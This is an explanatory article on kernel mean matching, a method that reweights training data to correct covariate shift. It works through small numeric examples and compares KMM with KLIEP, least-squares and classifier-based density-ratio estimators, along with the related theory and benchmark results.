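# Kernel mean matching: correcting covariate shift by reweighting training data

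## What goes wrong when training and test inputs differ, and how does reweighting help?

Kernel mean matching (KMM) is a machine-learning method for correcting a mismatch between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. It gives each training example a weight, so that the weighted training inputs resemble a second set of inputs from the setting where the model will be used. The second set doesn't need labels, which are the correct answers for each input. Huang, Smola and colleagues introduced KMM in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, presented at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2006.

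In supervised learning, a model learns from pairs (x, y), where the input x might be a patient's age and test results and the output y a diagnosis. Training looks for the model with the smallest average loss on these pairs, where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. This average is a fair guide to later performance if the training and test examples come from the same distribution, but often they don't.

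### Covariate shift and sample selection bias

The 2006 paper gives an example from breast-cancer screening. Suppose someone builds a diagnostic model from the records of women who attended a screening programme. Most of them are middle-aged, and many had been screened in the preceding three years, so their risk is low. The records therefore differ from the general population in age, which is a bias in x, and contain very few cancers, which Huang and colleagues class as a bias in y given x.

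If only the ages differed, this would be covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes between training and test but the distribution of y given x stays the same. Amos Storkey gives an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. In it, x is a person's recent smoking habits and y is whether they develop lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people have each habit, but not the risk that goes with a given habit.

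Sample selection bias describes how the data came about: examples enter the sample with unequal probabilities. Whether this produces covariate shift depends on what drives the selection. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | x, selected) = P(y | x) × P(selected | x, y) / P(selected | x).

The last two factors cancel, leaving the distribution of y given x unchanged, when selection depends on x alone, but not when it also depends on y. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 women of the same age have cancer, and that a healthy woman enters the records with probability 0.5 and a woman with cancer with probability 0.1. On average, the records then hold 495 healthy women and one with cancer, a rate of 0.2% instead of the true 1%. Weights that depend only on age cannot correct this, because all 496 women get the same weight.

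Sometimes a better choice of x lets reweighting correct the second bias. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, points out that x must include every variable that affects selection, even one with no direct effect on the outcome. In the screening example, one such variable is the date of a woman's last screening. If the low cancer rate comes entirely from recent screening, adding that date to x turns the second bias into more covariate shift. If women with symptoms go straight to a specialist and never enter the records, adding the date won't help.

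When selection depends on y alone, the mix of outputs changes but the distribution of inputs for each output stays the same. This is called target shift. The right weight is then a function of y, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) sets out, and finding it is a separate problem. The literature uses the term "sample selection bias" inconsistently. Zadrozny uses it mainly for selection on x, Storkey uses it for selection that involves y, and the 2006 paper has it in its title but assumes covariate shift. Huang and colleagues say they need this assumption because nobody can infer a good model from the training sample if y given x may change arbitrarily. Nobody can confirm the assumption from unlabelled test inputs either, since they contain no y.

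### The importance-weighting identity

Write p(x) for the density of the training inputs, q(x) for the density of the test inputs and ℓ(x, y) for a model's loss on one example. Under covariate shift both populations share the same p(y | x), so the expected test loss is

E_test[ℓ] = ∫∫ ℓ(x, y) p(y | x) q(x) dy dx.

Multiply and divide by p(x) inside the integral:

E_test[ℓ] = ∫∫ [q(x) / p(x)] ℓ(x, y) p(y | x) p(x) dy dx = E_train[β(x) ℓ(x, y)], where β(x) = q(x) / p(x).

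The function β(x) is the test density of the input x divided by its training density. If the loss is multiplied by β(x), its expected value on the training distribution equals the expected loss on the test distribution. Importance weighting estimates this value by averaging β(x)ℓ(x, y) over the training examples. Inputs that are rarer in training than in testing count for more, and inputs that are more common in training count for less.

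The first line of the derivation requires p(y | x) to be the same in both populations. The division by p(x) requires p(x) to be positive wherever q(x) is, so the support of the training distribution (the region where it puts any probability) must cover that of the test distribution. Zadrozny derives the same weights by modeling how training examples are selected. The weights are then P(selected) / P(selected | x), and the matching requirement is that every x has some chance of selection.

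Dividing by one density and multiplying by another is importance sampling, a standard tool for computing integrals by simulation that predates the literature on covariate shift. The statistical treatment of covariate shift goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which studies which weights give the best fitted model rather than which give an unbiased loss. In large samples, the best weight is the density ratio if the model is misspecified, meaning that its family does not contain the true relation between x and y (for example, straight lines fitted to a curve). If the model is correctly specified, it is best not to weight at all. At moderate sample sizes the best choice lies in between, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) describes a compromise that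 raises the density ratio β(x) to a power between 0 and 1. Importance weighting is still widely used. For example, *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from Shimodaira's weights.

### Four training points

A hypothetical training set has three examples at x = 0 and one at x = 1, while the test population is split equally between the two values. A model errs 10% of the time at x = 0 and 40% of the time at x = 1.

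| Input | Training share | Test share | Weight β(x) | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 10% |
| x = 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 40% |

The unweighted training error is (3 × 10% + 40%) / 4 = 17.5%, which underestimates the test error because three quarters of the training data come from the region where the model is more accurate. The weighted training error is (3 × 2/3 × 10% + 2 × 40%) / 4 = 25%, which equals the test error.

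These are expected rates. With actual labels, the model gets the single example at x = 1 either right or wrong, and that outcome moves the estimate by 50 percentage points at weight 2, compared with 25 without weights. Reweighting has removed the bias but made the estimate depend more heavily on fewer examples.

The usual measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, the square of the number of training examples divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 16 / (3 × 4/9 + 4) = 3, down from 4. It is meant to approximate the number of examples from the test distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. But *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the approximation is loose, because the formula depends only on the weights and not on the quantity being averaged.

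An example with four training points shows the gap between the formula's figure and the estimate's actual precision. The inputs are fixed, and only the labels vary, independently of one another. When the model errs 10% of the time at 0 and 40% at 1, the formula gives 3, and the weighted estimate is about as precise as an average over 2.8 test examples. If the two error rates are swapped, the weights, the formula's figure and the true test error of 25% all stay the same, but the estimate becomes as precise as an average over 4.4 test examples. The formula could not give that figure, because its result never exceeds the actual sample size. A low result is a reasonable warning that the weights are very unequal, but it should not be read as a count of equivalent test examples.

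### Where no weights can help

Now suppose the test inputs are split equally among x = 0, 1 and 2. The training set has nothing at 2, so the density ratio there is 1/3 divided by zero. The ratios at 0 and 1 are 4/9 and 4/3, and with them the weighted error comes to 16.7%, which counts only the errors at those two inputs. The true test error could be anything from 16.7% to 50%, depending on how the model does at 2, and the training labels give no information about that. Rescaling the weights to average one makes the problem harder to notice, because the weighted error is then 25% again and nothing looks wrong. One can assume that the model does about as well at 2 as at 1, but that assumption has to come from outside the data.

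The ratio can also be unbounded when the support condition holds. Liu and colleagues give the example of training inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and test inputs with density −log x, where β(x) = −log x goes to infinity as x approaches 0. The unbounded ratio does limited harm here because the average of β² under the training distribution is 2, so in a large sample the effective sample size is about half the actual one. The loss is greater when the ratio is large over a region that holds much of the test probability.

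### Why not estimate the two densities?

So far both densities were known. In practice we have only samples of training and test inputs. We could estimate p from the training inputs and q from the test inputs, then divide q by p, but Huang and colleagues object that small errors in the estimate of p can produce very large weights. Suppose that at some input the true training density is 0.01 and the true test density is 0.1, so the weight should be 10. If the estimate of p is 0.001, the weight becomes 100. The same error of 0.009 in the estimate of q would change the weight only to 9.1 or 10.9. If 99 other training examples have weight 1, the one with weight 100 carries about half of the total weight, and after the weights are rescaled to average one, the effective sample size of the 100 examples is about 4.

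The errors are also unlikely to be small. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) stress in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* that density estimation is hard when x has many components. The breast tumour data set in the 2006 paper, for example, has 699 examples, each with nine features that take integer values from 0 to 9. A histogram with one cell for each combination of values would have a billion cells, nearly all of them empty.

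Huang and colleagues' second objection is that estimating two complete densities is more work than the problem requires, since reweighting needs only one number per training example. Estimating the density ratio directly has since become the dominant strategy, according to *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026). KMM was an early example of this approach, and it gets its weights by matching averages.

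### Matching averages

For the four points above, we can find the weights without estimating any densities. Each example at x = 0 gets a weight a, and the example at x = 1 gets a weight b. We require the weights to average one and the weighted mean of the training inputs to equal the test mean, 1/2. The first condition gives 3a + b = 4 and the second gives b / 4 = 1/2. So b = 2 and a = 2/3, which are the true density ratios.

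Matching the mean worked because x took only two values, and the mean of such a variable fixes its whole distribution. With three values, it can fail. Suppose the training inputs are split equally among −1, 0 and 1, and the test inputs equally between −1 and 1. Both means are zero, so equal weights match them but correct nothing. The spread still differs, since the average of x² is 2/3 in training and 1 in testing. If the weights must match that average too, the only solution is a weight of 3/2 on −1 and 1 and a weight of 0 on 0, which are again the true ratios of test to training probability.

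Gretton's tutorial *Representing and comparing probabilities* (2017) compares three pairs of distributions: two bell curves with different means, two with the same mean but different variances, and a bell curve and a more sharply peaked distribution with the same mean and variance. Telling the last pair apart requires averages of higher-order features. Kimura and Hino note that matching any finite number of such averages is not guaranteed to give the true density ratio, however much data there is.

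Kernels make it possible to match infinitely many features. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that gives the inner product of the feature vectors of x and x′ without computing the vectors themselves, and it works as a measure of similarity between inputs. For example, if the feature vector is φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²), the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′) is 1 + 2xx′ + x²x′², so the kernel is k(x, x′) = (1 + xx′)². The Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²) in its simplest form, corresponds to a feature vector with infinitely many entries and is just as easy to compute.

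The feature mean of a distribution or a sample is its average feature vector. For the three-entry vector above, it contains the mean and the average square, which together give the variance. Universal kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel on a bounded closed domain, are rich enough that different distributions always have different feature means, so the feature mean fully determines the distribution. Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016) add in their review, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, that the feature mean is easier to estimate from a sample than the distribution itself.

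The comparison also doesn't require computing the infinite vectors, because the squared distance between two feature means equals the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average across the two. For the four training points and their test population, the Gaussian kernel gives a squared distance of about 0.08 with equal weights and exactly zero with weights of 2/3 and 2. KMM searches for the weights that minimize this distance.

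## How does kernel mean matching find the weights?

The ideal version of KMM assumes full knowledge of the training density p and of the feature mean of the test distribution q. The task is to find a weighting function β(x) that solves

minimise ‖E_p[β(x)Φ(x)] − E_q[Φ(x)]‖ subject to β(x) ≥ 0 and E_p[β(x)] = 1.

Here Φ(x) is the feature vector of x, and E_p and E_q are averages over the training and test distributions. The first average is the feature mean of the training distribution after reweighting. The two conditions ensure that β(x)p(x) is never negative and integrates to one, so it is a probability density.

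### Why the density ratio is the only solution

The true density ratio q/p satisfies both conditions. By the importance-weighting identity, it also makes the distance zero, the smallest possible value.

If any other function β also brings the objective to zero, then β(x)p(x) is a probability density with the same feature mean as q. Under a universal kernel, distributions with the same feature mean are identical, so β(x)p(x) = q(x), and β(x) is the density ratio q(x)/p(x) wherever p(x) is positive. If the training support does not cover the test support, no weighting can turn p into q, and the minimum stays above zero.

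Huang and colleagues prove, in a technical report that accompanies the 2006 paper, that two different distributions have different feature means if the kernel is universal. Call a function f linear in the features if f(x) is the inner product of Φ(x) with some fixed vector, and call the length of that vector the norm of f. The distance between two feature means equals the largest difference between the averages of f under the two distributions, over all such functions with norm at most one. If the distributions differ, some continuous function g has averages under them that differ by some d > 0. A kernel is universal if functions linear in its features can approximate every continuous function on the domain as closely as desired, so one of them, f, stays within d/4 of g everywhere. Replacing g with f changes each average by at most d/4, so the averages of f still differ by at least d/2, and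 the feature means differ.

This remains the usual justification for KMM, and *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) restates it under the same assumptions about support and kernel. In *KMM-CP*, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) require only a "characteristic" kernel. Such a kernel by definition gives different distributions different feature means, which is all the uniqueness argument uses.

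### From distributions to samples

In practice there are m training inputs x₁, …, x_m and m′ test inputs x′₁, …, x′_m′, and sample averages replace the exact ones. KMM now looks for m numbers β₁, …, β_m instead of a function. The squared distance expands to

‖(1/m) Σᵢ βᵢΦ(xᵢ) − (1/m′) Σⱼ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖² = (1/m²) βᵀKβ − (2/m²) κᵀβ + constant.

In this formula β is the column of weights, and K is the m-by-m matrix of similarities between training inputs, with entries Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). The column κ has entries κᵢ = (m/m′) Σⱼ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ), so κᵢ is m times the average similarity of training example i to the test inputs. Written out, βᵀKβ is the sum of βᵢβⱼKᵢⱼ over all pairs and κᵀβ is the sum of κᵢβᵢ. The constant involves only the test inputs. Dropping it and multiplying by m²/2 leaves the quadratic program that Huang and colleagues solve:

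minimise ½βᵀKβ − κᵀβ subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and |Σᵢ βᵢ − m| ≤ mε.

The term −κᵀβ lowers the objective when weight goes to training examples that resemble many test inputs. The term ½βᵀKβ raises it when weight goes to examples that resemble one another, so near-identical examples share weight. The cap B limits the weight of any one example. The last constraint keeps the average weight between 1 − ε and 1 + ε.

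Requiring the weights to average exactly one would be too strict, because the true density ratios average one over the whole training distribution, but their average over a sample of m examples varies. If no ratio exceeds B, the standard deviation of the sample average is at most B/(2√m), so Huang and colleagues recommend a tolerance ε of the order of B/√m. *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching* (2026) uses the same program and describes this choice of tolerance as common.

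The problem is convex, which means that it has no false minima where a solver could get stuck.

### The four-point example, with and without a tight cap

Take the three training examples at x = 0 and the one at x = 1 again, with two test inputs, one at each location. Let the kernel be exp(−(x − x′)²/2), so that k(0, 1) = 0.607. Each training example has similarity 1 to one test input and 0.607 to the other, so every κᵢ equals (4/2)(1 + 0.607) = 3.213. Write A for the total weight on the three examples at 0 and b for the weight at 1. The objective becomes

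½(A² + b² + 2 × 0.607 × Ab) − 3.213(A + b).

Setting both derivatives to zero gives A + 0.607b = 3.213 and 0.607A + b = 3.213, so A = b = 2. Dividing the total at x = 0 equally gives each example there a weight of 2/3. These weights are again the true density ratios. Since κ is the same for all four examples, the difference in their weights comes entirely from the quadratic term.

The program allows identical examples to have different weights. Weights of 2, 0 and 0 on the three identical examples give the same objective value as weights of 2/3 each, but they lower the effective sample size from 3 to 2.

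Suppose B = 1.5 and ε = 0.1. The weight at x = 1 then stops at the cap of 1.5, and the first equation gives A = 3.213 − 0.607 × 1.5 = 2.303, or about 0.768 per example. The weights sum to 3.80, inside the permitted range of 3.6 to 4.4, so the tolerance has no effect. The cap reduces the share of the total weight at x = 1 from 50% to 39%. With the earlier error rates, and the weights scaled to average one, the weighted error is 21.8%. This lies between the unweighted 17.5% and the true 25%, so the cap leaves part of the bias uncorrected, but it raises the effective sample size from 3 to 3.6.

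### The link to novelty detection

Huang and colleagues point out that their quadratic program resembles the one-class support vector machine, which learns a region containing most of a data set and flags points outside it as novel. When its weights are scaled to average one, the one-class machine minimises only ½βᵀKβ, with each weight capped at 1/ν, where ν is the largest share of the training points that may fall outside the region. Because this formula doesn't include test inputs, the weight goes to examples unlike the rest, which mark the region's edge.

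KMM adds the term in κ, which moves weight towards examples near the test inputs. When κ is the same for every training example and the weights must average exactly one, this term is constant, so KMM and the one-class machine have the same solution. Both conditions hold in the four-point example, so the one-class machine would also put half its weight on the lone example at x = 1.

### Training a model with the weights

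Any learner that minimises a sum of losses can use the weights by multiplying the loss on each example i by βᵢ. In logistic regression, for instance, βᵢ multiplies the example's log-likelihood.

A support vector machine classifies an input by a weighted vote of training examples, where the coefficient αᵢ measures the influence of example i. Training minimises a penalty on model complexity plus C times the sum of the margin violations, the amounts by which examples fall short of a safe distance from the decision boundary. In the two-class case, this keeps every αᵢ between 0 and C. Multiplying each example's violation by its weight βᵢ changes the upper limit to βᵢC. With C = 1 in the four-point example, the three points at x = 0 can have a combined influence of at most 2, the same limit as the single point at x = 1.

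Kernel ridge regression predicts f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢk(xᵢ, x) and minimises the squared errors plus λ times a penalty on the size of f. The weighted version has the solution

α = (K + λD⁻¹)⁻¹y,

where y is the column of training outputs, D is the diagonal matrix of the weights, and K comes from the learner's own kernel. Ordinary ridge regression has λ in each diagonal position where this formula has λ/βᵢ. An example with weight 2 gets half the usual regularisation, so the fitted function follows it more closely.

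The formula fails if any weight is zero, and KMM often produces zero weights, so *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) states its version only for positive weights. Solving (DK + λI)α = Dy, where I is the identity matrix, gives the same answer for positive weights and also works with zeros. Scaling the weights to average one first helps, because weights that average 0.1 have the same effect as a tenfold increase in λ.

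### Choosing the kernel width, the cap and the tolerance

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²)), has a width σ that sets how far apart two inputs can be and still count as similar. If σ is tiny, no two distinct inputs count as similar, so κ is close to zero and K is close to the identity matrix. The program then spreads the smallest permitted total weight evenly over all examples, which amounts to no correction. If σ is huge, all similarities are close to one and the distance depends almost entirely on the total weight, so very different sets of weights can give almost the same distance.

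Supervised learning usually makes such choices by cross-validation, which fits a model on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. Sugiyama and colleagues explain that this is circular under covariate shift. The held-out data come from the training distribution, so their errors need importance weights, which are what we are trying to choose. (Once the weights are fixed, importance-weighted cross-validation can still choose the learner's settings.) Comparing KMM's minimised distance across kernel widths does not work either, because each kernel measures distance on its own scale, and a wide enough kernel makes the distance tiny for almost any weights that average one.

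A common rule of thumb sets the width σ to the median distance between training inputs. Wen, Greiner and Schuurmans (2015), in *Correcting Covariate Shift with the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm*, used this rule in their experiments and still found σ hard to tune. *Inverse Density as an Inverse Problem* (2013) describes a check that needs no labels. For any function u, the weighted average of u over the training inputs should match its plain average over the test inputs, so each candidate width can be scored by how closely these averages match across a fixed set of functions. The individual coordinates of x were not a rich enough set. KMM can use this check with held-out test inputs, since the check needs weights only at the training points.

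The 2006 paper sets B = 1000 and ε = (√m − 1)/√m, which leaves both constraints very loose. With 100 training examples, ε is 0.9, so the average weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. The weights then sum to at most 190, so no single weight can come near the cap of 1000. By the same arithmetic, B = 1000 has no effect with fewer than 512 training examples, which is the case in 13 of the paper's 23 benchmark comparisons. The rule ε = B/√m doesn't help when B is this large, because ε falls below one only with more than a million examples.

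The tolerance can be tighter than B/√m. If the density ratio averages one and never exceeds B, its variance is at most B − 1, so its average over a sample of m points has a standard deviation of at most √((B − 1)/m). For B = 10 and m = 1,000, this is 0.09, compared with 0.32 for B/√m. Some versions drop the tolerance. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov, 2026) keeps only the cap and lets the matching determine the total weight.

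Raising the cap B reduces the remaining distance between the feature means but usually also reduces the effective sample size. A user can track both without labels. Laghuvarapu and colleagues, who use KMM to calibrate sets of predicted labels, derive an error bound that gets worse as the distance grows and as the effective sample size shrinks. It is sensible to solve the program for several values of B and stop raising the cap once the distance has almost stopped falling.

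If some test inputs lie far from all the training data, no value of B works well. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore also give each test input a weight between 0 and 1, and choose the training and test weights together. The optimization can then drop the distant test inputs, as long as the average test weight stays above a chosen minimum. This makes the correction more reliable for the remaining inputs, but the dropped inputs get no correction.

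### Large training sets

The matrix K has m² entries. With 100,000 training examples, that is 10 billion entries, which take up 80 gigabytes at 8 bytes each. An ordinary gradient method uses all of them at every step.

Wen and colleagues use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm to reduce the work per step from order m² to order m. Each step finds the one training example that most improves the match and shifts a fraction of the total weight onto it. Each update uses only one column of K.

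In their experiments on 128 training and 128 test points, three solvers also reached nearly the same distance with markedly different weights, and the straight lines fitted with those weights differed slightly. The three identical examples at x = 0 are an extreme case, because only their total weight is determined. Wen and colleagues found no criterion in the literature for choosing between such solutions. One simple remedy is to add a small multiple of Σβᵢ² to the objective, which makes the solution unique and favours even weights.

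Another way to reduce computation is to split the data. *Some Notes Concerning a Generalized KMM-Type Optimization Method for Density Ratio Estimation* (Alecsa, 2023) reviews several such methods. Ensemble KMM divides the test inputs into parts, solves one problem for each, and averages the weights. This leaves K as large as before, so later variants also draw repeated samples from the training data and merge the results.

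### Estimating the ratio as a function

KMM produces weights only at the training points, so a labelled example that arrives later has no weight until the program is solved again. Several other methods estimate the density ratio as a function w(x) defined for every input, which also makes them easier to tune.

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, introduced the best-known early alternative in 2007. Their Kullback-Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) models w(x) as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on test inputs, with non-negative coefficients. If w is right, w(x)p(x) equals the test density. KLIEP minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, from the test density to w(x)p(x). The only part of the divergence that depends on w is −E_q[log w(x)], so the problem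 becomes

maximise Σⱼ log w(x′ⱼ) subject to Σᵢ w(xᵢ) = m.

The average of log w(x) over held-out test inputs is then a fair score for any width, because it estimates the same quantity each time. For the four points, a width of 1 makes the bumps too broad to reach the true ratios, and the best KLIEP can do is 0.86 at x = 0 and 1.42 at x = 1, with an average log of 0.10. A width of 0.5 allows the exact values 2/3 and 2 and raises the score to 0.14. (With so few points these scores use the fitted test inputs themselves.)

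Least-squares methods choose w to minimise its average squared difference from the true ratio. The unknown ratio drops out in much the same way, leaving ½E_p[w²] − E_q[w] plus a penalty on large coefficients. *Condition Number Analysis of Kernel-based Density Ratio Estimation* (Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama, 2009) explains that the solution and the leave-one-out cross-validation score can each be computed with a single matrix formula. Some estimates can be negative, and the usual fix is to replace them with zero. The same paper proves that a kernel version of the least-squares problem is numerically better conditioned than a variant of KMM that also estimates a function, so it converges faster and is less sensitive to rounding. *A density ratio framework for evaluating the utility of synthetic data* (2024) describes an R package that selects the kernel width and the penalty by cross-validation.

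A third approach trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (m/m′) × P(test | x) / P(training | x).

At x = 0 in the four-point example, there are three training inputs and one test input, so the formula gives (4/2) × (1/3) = 2/3. At x = 1 there is one of each, so it gives 2. Any probabilistic classifier can be used, and ordinary cross-validation can tune it. When the classifier is confident that an input comes from the test set, small changes in its probability change the weight a lot. If P(test | x) rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the weight grows about tenfold. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), the classifier approach had no guarantee covering the whole procedure until that paper gave one for logistic regression. The paper also calls KMM the most popular algorithm for covariate shift.

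Sugiyama and colleagues compared most of these methods in 2008 on nine benchmark data sets, with 100 training examples and 500 test inputs in each of 100 runs. They scaled the inputs to between 0 and 1, tried ten kernel widths for KMM and reported results for three. The figures below are test errors relative to those from training without weights, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

| Data set | KMM, width 0.01 | KMM, width 0.3 | KMM, width 1 | KLIEP | Logistic regression |
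| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| kin-8fm (regression) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.95 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| abalone (regression) | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| twonorm (classification) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Average of all nine | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.07 |

At a width of 0.01, KMM changes almost nothing, as expected when no two inputs count as similar. A width of 1 nearly doubles the error on kin-8fm but is the best of the three on abalone, so no single width suits every data set. Estimating the two densities separately gave an average of 1.07, worse than using no weights.

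KLIEP's lead over KMM seems to come mostly from tuning. KMM also averages 0.95 if one picks the best of the three reported widths for each data set in hindsight. That figure overstates how well KMM would do in practice, because making those choices requires test labels. However, the comparison used the loose 2006 settings, under which the cap cannot affect the weights with 100 training examples, so it doesn't show how KMM would have done with a tighter cap.

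## When does the reweighting improve a model?

In a finite sample, even the true density ratios leave a gap between the weighted training mean and the test mean in feature space. Huang and colleagues give a bound on it. If no ratio exceeds B and no feature vector is longer than R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

(1 + √(2 log(2/δ))) · R · √(B²/m + 1/m′).

For the Gaussian kernel, R = 1. With 10,000 points in each sample and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.05 for B = 1, 0.37 for B = 10 and 37 for B = 1000. The bound for B = 1000 is useless, because the two means can't be more than 2 apart when R = 1 and the weights average one.

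The bound is loose if few inputs have ratios near B. The root-mean-square gap is at most R√(E_p[β²]/m + 1/m′), and E_p[β²] never exceeds B, so for B = 1000 the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.32. Since m/E_p[β²] is roughly the effective sample size, this gap depends on how unequal the weights are overall, not just on the largest one.

KMM minimises this distance, so the distance under its weights is no larger than under the true ratios, provided the true ratios satisfy its constraints. Its weights still needn't be close to the true ratios, as Huang and colleagues point out and as the three identical examples at x = 0 showed.

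### From matched means to test loss

Inaccurate weights can still give an accurate estimate of test loss if they bring the weighted training mean of the features close to the test mean. For a model fixed in advance, let g(x) be its average loss at input x, and suppose that g is linear in the features with norm C. Then the weighted training average of g differs from its test average by at most C times the gap between the two feature means.

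This is the idea behind the risk bounds in *Covariate Shift by Kernel Mean Matching* (2009), a chapter by the 2006 authors and Marcel Schmittfull in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. It may also explain why KMM sometimes beats the true density ratios in experiments. The true ratios are correct for the whole population, but KMM's weights also compensate for random variation in the particular samples.

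Randomness in the labels adds a second error. *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift* (Yu and Szepesvári, 2012) shows that, for losses between 0 and 1, this error is at most 1.36 divided by the square root of the effective sample size, with 95% probability. For an effective sample size of 100, the bound is about 0.14.

The assumption about g is harder to defend. Functions that are linear in the Gaussian kernel's features are infinitely smooth, while a classifier's error rate usually jumps at its decision boundary. Yu and Szepesvári call the assumption impossible to verify and almost certainly false in practice, and they study what happens without it.

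### How fast does the error shrink?

Yu and Szepesvári study the simplest version of the problem, estimating the average test output. Replacing each output with a model's loss turns this into estimating test loss. When f(x), the average output at input x, is linear in the features, KMM's error shrinks like 1/√m + 1/√m′, so halving it takes four times as much data.

Otherwise, f can be approximated by a function h that is linear in the features. KMM's error on h is at most proportional to the norm of h times the gap, and the remainder f − h contributes at most about B times its average size. A closer approximation reduces the second bound but usually needs an h with a larger norm, which increases the first. A universal kernel guarantees that close approximations exist, but not that their norms are small.

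The rate therefore depends on how quickly the norm has to grow. If the best approximation with norm at most N differs from f by about N^(−θ/2), KMM's error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−θ/(2θ+4)), where n is the smaller of the two sample sizes. For θ = 2 this is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. The worst case is a Gaussian kernel used to approximate a function with only a limited number of derivatives. The bound then shrinks like a power of 1/log n. If that power is one, halving the bound requires squaring the sample size, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. These are upper bounds, so the actual error may fall faster.

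An alternative that needs no weights is to fit a regression to the training data, predict the output for each test input, and average the predictions. Yu and Szepesvári compared KMM with this plug-in method and concluded that KMM was superior. Their bound for the plug-in method shrinks no faster than m^(−1/4) with training sample size m, however smooth f is, compared with m^(−1/2) for KMM. Lang, Zhang and Liu (2026) still cite this comparison in *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* as evidence that plug-in estimators are generally inferior.

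That conclusion now looks too strong. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) considers the case where outputs are noiseless and f has norm at most M. To reach an error of ε, KMM then needs about (MB/ε)² training points and (M/ε)² test points, up to constants. For M = 1, B = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000 training points and 400 test points. But a plug-in method that fits f by minimising absolute errors has the same guarantee. The 2012 comparison used two upper bounds, and the plug-in bound was loose, at least in this case. The 2025 paper still describes KMM as better in practice, and concludes that the standard theory doesn't explain why.

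The same paper also weakens the case against estimating the two densities separately. The ratio of the two estimates is accurate enough to recover the test average of any bounded f if both distributions belong to families that can be learned efficiently and one discards examples whose estimated ratio exceeds a threshold. For Gaussian distributions in d dimensions that are close to each other, about d²/ε² points suffice. This approach requires assumptions about the densities, while KMM's guarantees require assumptions about f, so the better choice depends on which the user knows more about.

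### Weighting only the residuals

Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift*, combine KMM with the plug-in method. They fit a regression ĝ to the training data and estimate the average test output by

(1/m) Σᵢ βᵢ(yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ)) + (1/m′) Σⱼ ĝ(x′ⱼ).

The first term uses KMM's weights to correct the bias of the second, which is the plug-in estimate. If ĝ fits reasonably well, the residuals yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ) are smaller than the outputs, so a large weight adds less error. The proven convergence rate improves from n^(−θ/(2θ+4)) to n^(−θ/(2θ+2)), or from n^(−1/4) to n^(−1/3) when θ = 2. Getting the better rate requires tuning the regression to the unknown θ, but a default setting still gives a rate no worse than KMM's.

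On breast tumour data with artificial selection bias, the combined method had the lowest test error in five of six comparisons. Its results were weaker in a simulation with ten-dimensional Gaussian inputs, where it had the lowest mean squared error in four of six settings but never beat KMM by more than 4%. KMM's error fell only from 0.95 to 0.93 when the training sample grew from 50 to 500, so most of that error was evidently not sampling noise, and more data of the same kind would not have helped much.

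### The 2006 experiments

Huang and colleagues mostly tested KMM on ordinary data sets from which they had removed training examples in a biased way. This let them compare KMM with unweighted training and with weighting by the true selection probabilities, which KMM does not use. In one experiment on the breast tumour data, they kept training examples with probability 0.2 if a chosen feature was at most 5, and 0.8 if it was higher. KMM beat unweighted training for all nine features, and matched or beat the true weights.

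In the main benchmark's 23 comparisons, KMM was the most accurate of the three methods in 13 and tied with the true weights in four. Its average error was lower than that of unweighted training in all 23. Some gains were small. On German credit data, for example, the error fell from 0.283 to 0.280, with a reported spread of 0.004. The paper also reports no improvement on the smaller data sets and attributes this to the loss of effective sample size.

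In seven of the 23 comparisons, selection depended on the output y. This violates covariate shift, so the theory behind KMM does not apply, but KMM still helped. This can happen in classification when the label is almost a function of the inputs. Selecting on the label is then almost the same as selecting on the inputs, and covariate shift nearly holds. On the breast tumour data, a classifier gets about 95% of labels right, so KMM can infer from the features which examples the selection made rarer. It could not do this in the screening example, where x was only a woman's age.

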